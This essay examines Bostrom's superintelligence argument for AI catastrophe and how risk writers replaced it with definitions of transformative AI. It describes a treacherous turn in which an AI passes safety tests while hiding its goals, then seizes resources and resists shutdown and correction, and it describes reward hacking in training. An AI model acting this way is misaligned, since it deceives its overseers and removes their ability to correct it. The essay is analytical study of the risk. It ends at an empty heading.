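# Transformative AI as a replacement for superintelligence in AI risk arguments

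## The argument from superintelligence and its premises

Since the early 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity, even extinction. Early arguments concerned superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond human ability. From 2016, many writers on AI risk argued instead from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of how intelligent it is. This starting point assumes less about what machines will be able to do. Judging whether it supports the same conclusion requires setting out the superintelligence argument step by step.

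The standard statement of the argument is *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Its preface compares humans with gorillas. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but a modest advantage in general intelligence gave humans language, technology and complex societies, and the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If machines surpassed humans in general intelligence, human fate would depend on the machines. The argument goes back to a 1965 essay by the British mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion".

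### What superintelligence means

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess engine that far outplays the world champion does not qualify, because it can only play chess.

*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to the third chapter of Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a software emulation of a human brain running at ten thousand times biological speed, which could read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that rate amount to about four and a half years of thinking. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of anything that exists today. For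 example, a million copies of one good engineer could each test a different design for the same chip. The group would get through work that no existing firm could, even though no copy would be brighter than the original. This form does best on problems that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and also thinks better, so it can manage tasks that humans cannot manage in practice at any speed. A chimpanzee given a thousand years would still not follow a proof in geometry, and humans might be similarly limited compared with such a system. Bostrom holds that each form could eventually build the other two.

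"Exceeds humans" could also mean exceeding any one human or exceeding all of them together. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, an earlier essay with the same title as the book, measures superintelligence against the best individual brains. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky does the same in *Superintelligent*, requiring performance that is either the best possible or better than all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), sets the bar for "superhuman" lower still, at systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

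Humanity combined is a far harder opponent than any one person. Billions of people divide their labour, store what they learn and command armies. A machine could outthink every individual physicist without outthinking the physics profession as a whole. Bostrom's model separates these two thresholds. *Superintelligence 6*, the guide to the fourth chapter of his book, describes machine intelligence first passing the level of a human, later reaching the point where one system matches all of human civilisation, and only after that becoming "strong superintelligence".

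### The seven premises

Bostrom does not set out a numbered list. The claims that carry the argument are spread over the book and a paper of 2012, and they come to seven:

1. AI comes to exceed humans greatly in nearly all domains.
2. It does so suddenly.
3. Its goals may be misaligned, meaning in conflict with what its developers or users intended, because intelligence does not fix goals.
4. Most goals give an agent reason to seek power.
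5. A misaligned AI can hide its goals until it is strong.
6. It gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.
7. The result is permanent and allows no second try.

The case for great superiority (premise 1) starts with hardware. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom says computer components run at about ten million times the speed of neurons, and the number a machine can use isn't limited by the size of a skull. Software adds further advantages, since engineers can edit or copy a digital mind, and Bostrom notes that each copy starts with everything its predecessors knew.

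Suddenness (premise 2) comes from a simple model of how a system improves:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human engineers. Bostrom calls the point where most of it starts to come from the system itself the crossover. From then on, a smarter system supplies more effort, which makes it smarter still. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence, the equation gives exponential growth when recalcitrance is constant and faster growth when it falls.

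*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that small makes no difference for a very long time. It becomes strong only when the product does most of the work of improving itself.

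Bostrom classifies takeoffs, the transitions from human-level AI to superintelligence, by how long they take. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. The 2009 essay describes a more dramatic version, in which a "seed AI" rewrites itself in ever shorter cycles and reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours.

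*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) is the main text for the premises about goals. Its orthogonality thesis is that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The thesis depends on a narrow sense of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system can be very skilled in this sense and use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach. Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, which is why premise 3 is that goals "may" be misaligned.

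In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) describe two reasons to expect misalignment in practice, both arising from how developers train AI. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles collecting points instead of trying to win the race. Second, a system may learn a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. An AI trained to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters learned to pick up shields, which helped, and it kept picking them up in places that had no monsters.

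The power-seeking premise (4) rests on what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, and acquiring better technology and resources. Modest goals offer only limited protection. An agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check the count repeatedly, and would have reason to continue as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued more.

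Concealment (premise 5) answers the objection that developers would test a system before releasing it. An AI with bad goals does best by behaving well while humans can still shut it down, so good behaviour in a test is to be expected whether an AI's goals are good or bad. Bostrom calls it a treacherous turn when a misaligned AI behaves well while weak, then turns on humans once it is strong enough to win. In the excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which driverless cars crash less and military robots hit fewer civilians as they get smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a general system, tests it in a closed environment and releases it after seeing it cooperate.

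He adds that the turn need not start from a plan to deceive. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might give helpful answers for years, until it became clever enough to realize that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably. It would then have a reason to hide the idea until nobody could stop it.

A decisive strategic advantage (premise 6) means enough superiority for complete world domination, and how much is enough depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not suffice now. Bostrom expects a misaligned system with such an advantage to prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences, and he writes that "we will only get one chance". This is premise 7, and it follows partly from premise 4, since an agent that wants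 to achieve its present goal has reason to stop others from altering it.

### From the premises to takeover

Writers use several terms, with different meanings, for the outcome they warn about. A takeover happens when AI systems seize control from humans against their will, by force or deception. Loss of control is broader and covers any case in which humans can no longer steer what AI systems or AI-run institutions do, whether or not anything seized power. An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or some other permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. People might survive one and still lose almost everything their descendants could have achieved. An outcome is irreversible if nothing humans do later can restore what they lost, so a takeover that people overthrow after ten years is not irreversible.

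One of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi, shows how the premises work together. Suppose a laboratory trains a system to do mathematics and computer science, and training happens to give it that goal.

The system reaches the level of a good human researcher and begins to improve its own design. Within weeks it is far better than any person at nearly everything, including strategy and persuasion (premises 1 and 2). Greater intelligence does not make it care about anything besides pi (premise 3). It has reason to acquire hardware and avoid shutdown because both help it compute more decimals (premise 4). Because the laboratory can still delete it, it answers questions politely and passes every safety test while it prepares (premise 5).

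The sixth chapter of *Superintelligence* divides this part of the scenario into phases. In the covert preparation phase, which follows recursive self-improvement, the AI works out a robust long-term plan and may conceal its intentions from its programmers. Overt implementation begins when it no longer needs to hide. By then its technology and planning outmatch those of every government (premise 6), and it takes the world's computers, power plants and raw materials. It has nothing against humans, but they might interfere and are made of usable matter. Humans try to shut the system down and fail, and they never get to build a corrected version because it protects both itself and its goal (premise 7). The takeover is irreversible and very probably an existential catastrophe.

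### Where the argument depends on sudden, vast superiority

The first two premises simply are the claim of vast and sudden superiority. The others depend on it to different degrees.

Of the argument's premises, the claim that goals may be misaligned depends least on superintelligence. The orthogonality thesis applies to more or less any level of intelligence, with small exceptions such as very simple systems, which may be unable to hold a complicated goal. The boat-racing system that went round in circles was misaligned despite being far below human level.

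The argument for power-seeking depends partly on superintelligence. Any agent able to plan can see that resources are useful. But when Bostrom argues that an agent would seek *unlimited* resources, he has in mind a "singleton", a superintelligence without significant rivals. He grants that agents competing with others of similar power may often not find it worthwhile to acquire more, and that other superintelligences complicate the reasoning in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend".

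Concealment has two parts, behaving well under observation and later making the treacherous turn. The first requires an AI to understand that humans are testing it and what they would do if they disliked the result, which is well short of superintelligence. The second comes, on Bostrom's account, when the AI is strong enough that resistance would fail. How strong it must be depends on who is resisting, so the distinction between outperforming individual people and outperforming humanity combined matters here too.

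No premise depends more on a sudden and vast change in capability than the decisive advantage. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change would produce such an advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without a fast change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional among technologies. He gave the example of a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a 10,000-fold rise would leave it with a modest fraction of world output. If the project took decades to grow that much, everyone else would be growing too. Bostrom attaches a similar condition to the takeover scenario in the sixth chapter. He thinks one can predict how it ends without knowing the machine's methods, at least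 "in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures prepared in advance.

Permanence also depends on an unmatched lead, because in Bostrom's account that lead lets the system block every later attempt at correction. An AI that had won a single conflict but still faced rivals of about its own strength would have no guarantee of being able to do this.

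## How transformative AI and related milestones are defined

Unlike a superintelligence, transformative AI could be worse than people at most things, because it is defined by how much it changes the world. From 2016, several researchers tried to specify how large the change must be and how to recognise it. Their definitions differ enough that a system can meet one but not another.

### A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution

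The term as risk writers use it goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a post by the head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His rough definition is AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since "comparable" leaves a lot to judgment, he added a detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

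- AI can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology, and people come to credit that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI can do, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned over half of all wages.
- A technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

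Observers could check only the jobs condition on the day developers finish a system. It depends on what AI can do and at what price, so a system can meet it before any employer has bought it. The science condition depends partly on what happens afterwards. If an AI had invented the steam engine, it would have taken a century or so to find out whether that met the condition. The condition on AI technology also depends on later events.

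Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. In the science condition, "unaided" describes what the systems could do without human help. He expects that human scientists might still work with such systems and make them even faster.

He calls the term "for the most part" less restrictive than superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. An AI that fit either description would probably meet the jobs condition, but an AI could also meet it without fitting either, by having an enormous effect through a few domains. One of his examples is AI that speeds up particular, very important areas of science and is limited everywhere else.

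Karnofsky wanted the term to include such cases partly because their benefits and risks "could be different" from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. He does not argue that AI meeting his definition would be dangerous in the way Bostrom describes, and he leaves risk for later posts. Applying Bostrom's conclusion to transformative AI therefore requires a separate argument.

Many readers thought "transformative AI" referred to a much smaller change than Karnofsky meant. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, blames the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far smaller change. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and found that they shifted much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two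 world wars.

He also distinguishes when a transition becomes certain from when it happens. He suggests that by 1810 the eventual effects of industrialisation may have been more or less guaranteed, although most had not yet happened. AI could likewise "lock in" a transition decades before it is visible in the statistics.

### Ten times the growth

The comparison with the industrial revolution is awkward because ordinary software has arguably already helped bring about a comparable transition. By one estimate, the world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840, and it grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, when computers spread.

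Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced the comparison with a number in a 2020 draft report. She defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The factor of ten comes from the past acceleration in world output, which grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850. Output now grows by 2–3% a year, so transformative AI would have to raise growth to 20–30%. In an interview by Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra explained that the economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Growth in the computer age, a little over 4% a year on the figures above, falls well short of a tenfold acceleration.

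The clause about profitable use makes the definition depend on the effect AI could have, whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose a laboratory builds software that could multiply growth by ten, but every government bans it. The software is still transformative under this definition, even though the economy doesn't change. Cotra also used this idea when she spoke to Docker in *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, describing systems "capable of causing" the acceleration.

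She told Filan that the definition deliberately leaves open what form the AI takes, which makes it less concrete. To make a forecast, she needed something more specific: a single trained model that would have the required effect once many copies of it were at work. She pictured such a model as a "virtual professional", which can do whatever a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as fast and as cheaply. She thought this would be sufficient but not quite necessary, since a transformative model might be somewhat less capable than a human overall, better at some things and with gaps elsewhere.

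So human ability is again the yardstick. To estimate how large the model must be, Cotra started from the computing power of the human brain. She divided that by ten because the model would not need to do everything a brain does, then multiplied by about a hundred because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved systems. The result was a model about ten times the size of the brain estimate.

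The research group Epoch AI, which published a guide to the report in 2022, suspected that Cotra would have used the same comparisons with the brain and evolution even if she had defined transformative AI somewhat differently. If that is right, her forecast is mainly about when AI will roughly match a human worker, and the tenfold growth is a further prediction about such AI's effect on the economy.

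People disagree about that prediction by a factor of a thousand or more. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra again for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that expectations among thoughtful people who have studied the question range from AGI adding 0.3 percentage points to annual growth to the economy growing by 1,000% a year or more at its peak. A virtual professional would be transformative under the high estimate but fall far short under the low one. Cotra has also lowered her standard for what counts as transformative, which is partly why she brought her expected date forward in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022).

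Defining transformative AI by economic growth also excludes some changes that most people would call transformative. An AI surveillance system that let one government suppress all dissent for centuries might add nothing to world output. It would not meet Cotra's definition but could meet Karnofsky's, which mentions surveillance.

### The work that AI can do

Other definitions are based on the work AI can take over. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky describes what he calls PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". This is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He says PASTA could be one system or several, and might be narrower than AGI.

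He sketches how a collection of AIs could come about. Developers train some AIs to write papers and others to design or criticise blueprints. They train "judge" AIs to spot errors or check for originality, and "manager" AIs to hand out the work. Firms build these systems for their own reasons, with no common plan, until eventually a collection of them can do everything in research that used to require a person. No AI in the collection has to be a brilliant scientist, or even able to do research alone.

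PASTA is defined by what AI can do, and the definition sets no minimum for how much scientific progress must speed up. Karnofsky expects a very large speed-up, because AI systems that do research could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more such systems. That prediction is separate from the definition and needs its own support. Machines could also take over research gradually over many years, with progress continuing at about its present pace, and the result would still be PASTA.

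In a 2023 study for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson replaced the single threshold with a scale that measures the percentage of cognitive tasks AI can do. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. For example, a plumber performs a cognitive task when inspecting a leak and deciding what to do about it, but not when turning the wrench.

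Tasks differ in importance, so the full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each one by what people earned doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = pay earned worldwide while doing the task ÷ all pay earned worldwide

If 2% of all workers' pay were for writing emails, an AI that could write all those emails and do nothing else would score 2%.

Davidson adds that AI must be able to do the task "readily", meaning that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. He also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI automates a task only if enough copies can run to replace everyone who does it. An AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks has therefore automated very little if there are only enough chips to run one copy.

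He then asks how long it would take to get from 20% automation to 100%. He acknowledges that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. One success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be close to transforming the economy. Roughly half of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion went to labour, so automating 20% of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. At 100%, AI could replace all human cognitive output.

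The scale is hard to use because nobody has a list of all the tasks in the economy, and the tasks change as new kinds of work appear. The weights are fixed at 2020 pay, so a task that hardly anyone did in 2020 gets almost no weight, however important it becomes.

### Degrees of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found that authors were using "transformative" for changes of very different sizes, and proposed three levels. All three involve the potential for "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it.

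Narrowly transformative AI could cause such change mainly in one sector, as nuclear weapons did in warfare. Transformative AI, without an adverb, could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could have effects large enough to shift the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore matches the radical level, while the same term in this scheme can mean only that AI's effects are comparable to electricity's.

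Their use of "irreversible" can also mislead, because the changes they have in mind need not be bad, unlike the irreversible losses in the argument about existential catastrophe. Electricity qualifies because withdrawing it now would probably kill a great many people. Their example of a society locked in to a technology is the QWERTY keyboard, an inferior layout that nearly everyone has kept using since the nineteenth century.

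Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also see a problem with Karnofsky's detailed definition, which requires one technology to be the main driver of a transition. Historians have not agreed that any single technology, even steam power, caused the industrial revolution by itself. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI may be a partial exception, since "AI" names a method that produces a cluster of technologies.

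### Capability, use and effect

The definitions mix up what AI can do, how widely people use it, and what happens as a result. PASTA and Davidson's percentages concern capability, although Davidson's automation measure also requires enough chips to run the copies. Karnofsky's rough definition concerns the result. Cotra's measures a capability by the result it would have if people used it fully. None of them measures how much people actually use AI, although an economic transition can't happen unless people use it.

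The *Takeoff speeds report* describes how AI's effects can arrive more slowly or more suddenly than its capabilities. Regulation and caution might keep very capable AI out of the economy for decades, so that its effects arrive slowly. In an extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until a misaligned AGI takes power by force, and everything changes at once with no warning from economic growth. The report treats economic output as a lagging indicator, which may change only long after AI has acquired dangerous abilities.

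Physical limits separate the two further, because building a house takes materials and machines as well as thought. In the model behind the report, if technology and physical capital stayed fixed, an unlimited supply of AI thinking would raise world output only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two.

If adoption is slow, a milestone defined by the full economic effect of human-level AI could come after superintelligence, reversing the order people expect. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a forecast in which superhuman AI usually arrives before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading through the economy.

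The same confusion affects the term AGI. *AGI*, a short guide from the AI testing organisation METR, lists definitions based on economic results, including $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10% a year. METR itself defines AGI by capability, as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on projects that last months. A company could earn $100 billion by selling a fairly weak product to a billion people, so profit is a poor measure of what the AI can do.

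Cotra told Wiblin about a panel in New York where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. Seven or eight of the ten or so panellists thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by 2030. Eight of ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked about the tension between these answers, some of them backed away from the definition and said that AGI more or less existed already.

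A hypothetical AI that automates only drug discovery shows how far the definitions diverge. Without human help, it chooses which biological process to target, designs the molecule, and plans and interprets the trials, but it cannot write a contract or design a bridge.

| Definition | What it measures | Does the drug-discovery AI qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough definition | Effect | Only if its drugs change civilisation |
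| Karnofsky, science condition | Capability and effect | Only if its drugs change civilisation |
| Karnofsky, jobs condition | Capability and cost | No |
| Karnofsky, AI-technology condition | Effect | No, since the drugs are not themselves AI |
| Cotra's tenfold growth | Effect under full use | Almost certainly not |
| Cotra's virtual professional | Capability | No |
| Karnofsky, PASTA | Capability | No, since it covers one field |
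| Davidson's share of tasks | Capability and number of copies | No, its share is far below 20% |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrow level | Potential effect | Probably, within medicine |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radical level | Potential effect | Only if its drugs change civilisation |

The growth test is the hardest for such a system to pass. If medicines made up 2% of the world economy and the AI doubled their output within a year, world growth would rise by two percentage points for that year only. Cotra's threshold requires growth to stay roughly twenty points higher.

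If one of the drugs stops people from ageing, the AI probably meets Karnofsky's rough definition and his science condition, because the drug transforms human life. The AI itself hasn't changed. It still does the same share of cognitive tasks and is no closer to being PASTA. Whether it counts as transformative under the rough definition therefore depends on a fact about human biology. It couldn't plan a takeover, because it has no grasp of strategy or persuasion, though a person might still use it to design a poison.

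### Goals and control

None of the definitions covers an AI's goals or who controls it. Karnofsky warns when introducing PASTA that such systems might, "depending on the details", have objectives of their own, but he treats this as a separate question from whether they can automate science. Davidson thinks it very likely that by 100% automation AI "could permanently disempower all of humanity if it wanted to", but his percentages measure progress towards that ability and not whether AI would want to use it. He also says his framework cannot predict, among other things, whether AI is superhuman at deception or whether misaligned AI would kill everyone.

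The definitions also don't specify who owns the AIs, so the AIs that do all the world's cognitive work could belong to one company, one government or a million competing firms. AI that made the economy grow by 25% a year would meet Cotra's definition whether the world was run by elected governments or by an AI that had seized power.

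## Why risk writers changed the milestone

Karnofsky approached transformative AI as a funder choosing which causes to support. In the 2016 post that introduced the term, he starts from how Open Philanthropy judges a cause's importance, which is by how many people a development would affect and how deeply. He adds that a funder willing to back long shots should also consider the largest effect imaginable. For American policy, that had meant changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He thought a larger scale was appropriate for AI, and asked whether it could match the most significant developments in history.

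That question leads naturally to a definition based on impact. Karnofsky also wanted to set aside debates that don't bear on impact, such as whether an AI would have human-like consciousness or emotions. And he wanted an inclusive term, because his forecast depended on there being many routes to transformative AI, including some that wouldn't require copying most of what a human brain does. None of these reasons is a criticism of Bostrom's argument.

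### Dropping the sudden jump

Other writers did reject the older argument's premise that AI would suddenly become far more capable. The main account of this change is Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, which he wrote at the Future of Humanity Institute in February 2019 and published unrevised that May.

In his analysis, *Superintelligence* combined three claims: misalignment is the source of the danger, AI capability will jump instead of rising gradually, and an existential catastrophe is therefore likely. The jump, which writers call a discontinuity, also supports parts of the argument besides the decisive strategic advantage. Developers can't learn by trial and error if the first dangerous system is also unbeatable, and a treacherous turn is more plausible if no weaker system has already tried to deceive people and failed.

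Adamczewski found that later arguments gave up one or more of these claims. Christiano and Grace dropped the claim about a jump but kept the one about misalignment. They argued that if misaligned AIs spread through the economy, even gradually, human values would eventually lose their influence over the future. Adamczewski thought they were undecided about whether to call that an existential risk. Other writers also dropped misalignment, and warned that people might misuse AI, that AI might make war between great powers more likely, or that competition might erode what people value. Adamczewski thought these risks were rarely existential in scale.

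In a summary under Adamczewski's post, a reader points out that a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far the strongest AI is ahead of the next strongest, while the gradual version depends on how far AIs in general are ahead of humans. The gap between AIs and humans could become enormous even if no AI gets far ahead of the others.

The gradual version also faces an objection that the sudden one avoids, which is that people would presumably correct faults that appeared first in weaker AIs. The same reader replied that a fault can be obvious and still hard to fix, and that a misaligned system may be "aligned enough" to stay useful. Another reader imagined decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help. This reader was confident that a 200-year transition would be slow enough, but less confident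 about faster ones.

### Garfinkel's review

Adamczewski noted that the newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, was dissatisfied with both sets of arguments. He explained why in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

He sees AI gradually taking over more tasks. The first system that can do everything a person can might then arrive in a world already full of very capable systems, and people would probably have seen smaller failures by then.

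Garfinkel also doubts the step from "most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power" to "the AIs we build will probably seek power". Whether they do depends on whether the process that produces the technology favours harmless designs. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane, for example, leave at least one window open, but nobody expects real aeroplanes to fly like that.

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question session, Garfinkel adds that an AI's goals and abilities develop together. If developers trained a house-cleaning robot purely to minimise dust, they would notice their mistake long before the robot could take over the world, and probably before it could turn a door knob. He concedes that this reassurance depends heavily on progress being continuous.

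In the same session he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.1–1%. He agreed that about 10% sounded reasonable for someone convinced by the older arguments, though he thought they might support a much higher figure. By his reckoning, losing confidence in those arguments lowers the estimated risk at least tenfold, but the remaining risk still justifies a lot of work.

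The newer arguments seemed more plausible to him, but many of them were essentially "a couple of blog posts written in the past year". He told Lempel and colleagues that he would not be comfortable urging people to commit millions of dollars or their careers based on those posts alone.

### Dropping superintelligence

Someone can reject the idea of a sudden jump in AI capabilities and still expect superintelligence. AI could far surpass human ability while following an established trend, if the trend is steep enough.

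*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a post responding to the same debate, uses weapons to explain what a jump would be. Early guns were in many ways worse than crossbows. They improved through a long series of inventions, and although progress sped up dramatically during the industrial revolution, no single step changed everything. Nuclear weapons arrived in one step, because a chain reaction is impossible until many separate breakthroughs come together. Christiano expects AI to develop more like guns. He expects AI that can make the economy grow by 50% a year to arrive before AI that can make it grow by 100%, probably years before.

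Christiano rejects a sudden jump, but this doesn't mean he expects AI to stop at human level. In an interview quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he describes "rough agreement" among safety researchers that progress has probably exploded by the time AI reaches human level. They disagree mainly about how much the world will have changed before then. So his rejection of a sudden jump isn't evidence that the argument for catastrophe works without superintelligence.

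The AI researcher Richard Ngo also separated the two ideas. His 2019 review, *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, covers much the same ground as Adamczewski's and includes an argument that relies only on AI having a very large impact. But the first premise of his own case for takeover risk, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), is that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans. None of his four premises requires a sudden jump.

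Karnofsky's milestone doesn't require superintelligence, but it allows for sudden change. He writes that AI's contributions to science might cause a "dramatic, possibly unexpected acceleration" in some transformative technology. He also expected AI that reached this milestone to be partly superhuman, because he thought an AI able to do most jobs would probably be far better than humans in some domains.

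Grace loosened both premises by dropping the jump and later setting the bar for "superhuman" only somewhat above the most capable human. Garfinkel doubts the jump and thinks many systems might be superhuman in different ways before any can do everything a person can. He says that if progress is that smooth, any line between having AGI and not having it will be blurry or arbitrary.

### What became easier to argue

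Transformative AI had several practical advantages as a milestone. Karnofsky mentioned some of them, and the rest show in how later writers used the idea, though that is weaker evidence of why they adopted it.

One advantage is a matter of probability. If any superintelligence would be transformative, then by any given date

P(transformative AI) ≥ P(superintelligence)

Karnofsky used similar reasoning when he cited a survey of AI researchers by Müller and Bostrom. Respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky considered that milestone mostly harder to reach than transformative AI, so the survey supported his own estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He didn't give the survey much weight because he thought respondents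 had answered off the cuff. He gave more weight to detailed discussions with three fairly junior researchers who were friends of his, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Replacing superintelligence with a more probable milestone strengthens the argument for risk only to the extent that the cases it adds are dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance of superintelligence by some date, and half of those cases end in catastrophe. The risk is 5%. Now suppose the chance of transformative AI, including superintelligence, is 40% by the same date. If the additional cases are all harmless, the risk is still 5%, and only one in eight cases of transformative AI ends in catastrophe.

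Forecasters also gained numbers to work with, though not immediately. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that trends offered "little to go on". The most relevant work he knew of tried to predict when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. Based on Muehlhauser's review of that work, he concluded that computers might already have reached that point, but that this was of very limited use for predicting what AI could do. Cotra's 2020 report made more use of such figures. It estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model and when someone would be willing to pay for it. Davidson added data on pay. But both used human work as the yardstick, and much the same calculations could be used to forecast AGI. Their forecasts depended on a measurable stand-in for the milestone, which the term "transformative" does not supply on its own.

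Arguments about work also avoid some disputes over what intelligence is. Garfinkel complained to Lempel and colleagues that the older arguments relied on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power" and "general intelligence". He suggested starting with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' database of the tasks people do at work, crossing off those that AI can do or has made pointless, and adding things that no human brain can do unaided, such as generating a convincing fake video. The list doesn't show what an AI would try to achieve, however, so an argument that AI would take over still needs a claim about its goals.

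It also became easier to discuss systems like those that already existed. Older accounts often featured a seed AI rewriting its own code. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, people talk about this less now that ordinary training produces such large gains. Yudkowsky, who coined "seed AI" in 1998, similarly said in 2017 that Go programs had improved impressively fast without anything resembling a seed AI.

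Present systems can also be evidence against the risk. Developers have trained AI to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can write down exact rules for either. Garfinkel asks why they couldn't also train it to understand human preferences. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an AI would misunderstand its instructions. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, whose treacherous AI implants electrodes in its sponsor's brain even though it understands that the sponsor would object.

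Finally, the comparison with past revolutions gave economists and historians something to study. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to people deciding which causes to support, Garfinkel (2018) starts from the possibility that AI will matter as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution and asks what that means for people now. A huge impact doesn't guarantee that anyone can influence it. In the question session, he points out that farming spread even though some evidence suggests people often preferred hunting and gathering. Groups that farmed gained an edge over those that didn't, so no single group could have stopped the spread. He thinks AI might be different if one political community came to dominate the rest, which is more likely if progress is sudden.

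The works discussed in Garfinkel's interview with Lempel and colleagues include a paper on AI and economic growth by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. Another is an essay by Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson on the principal-agent literature, which studies how people can delegate work to someone whose interests differ from their own. For officials, Garfinkel draws a comparison with climate change. Governments have handled it badly, but they are much better off with a forecast than they would be if they woke up one day to a different climate. We can only guess whether anyone changed the milestone in order to attract economists or officials.

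### What the shift shows about the older argument

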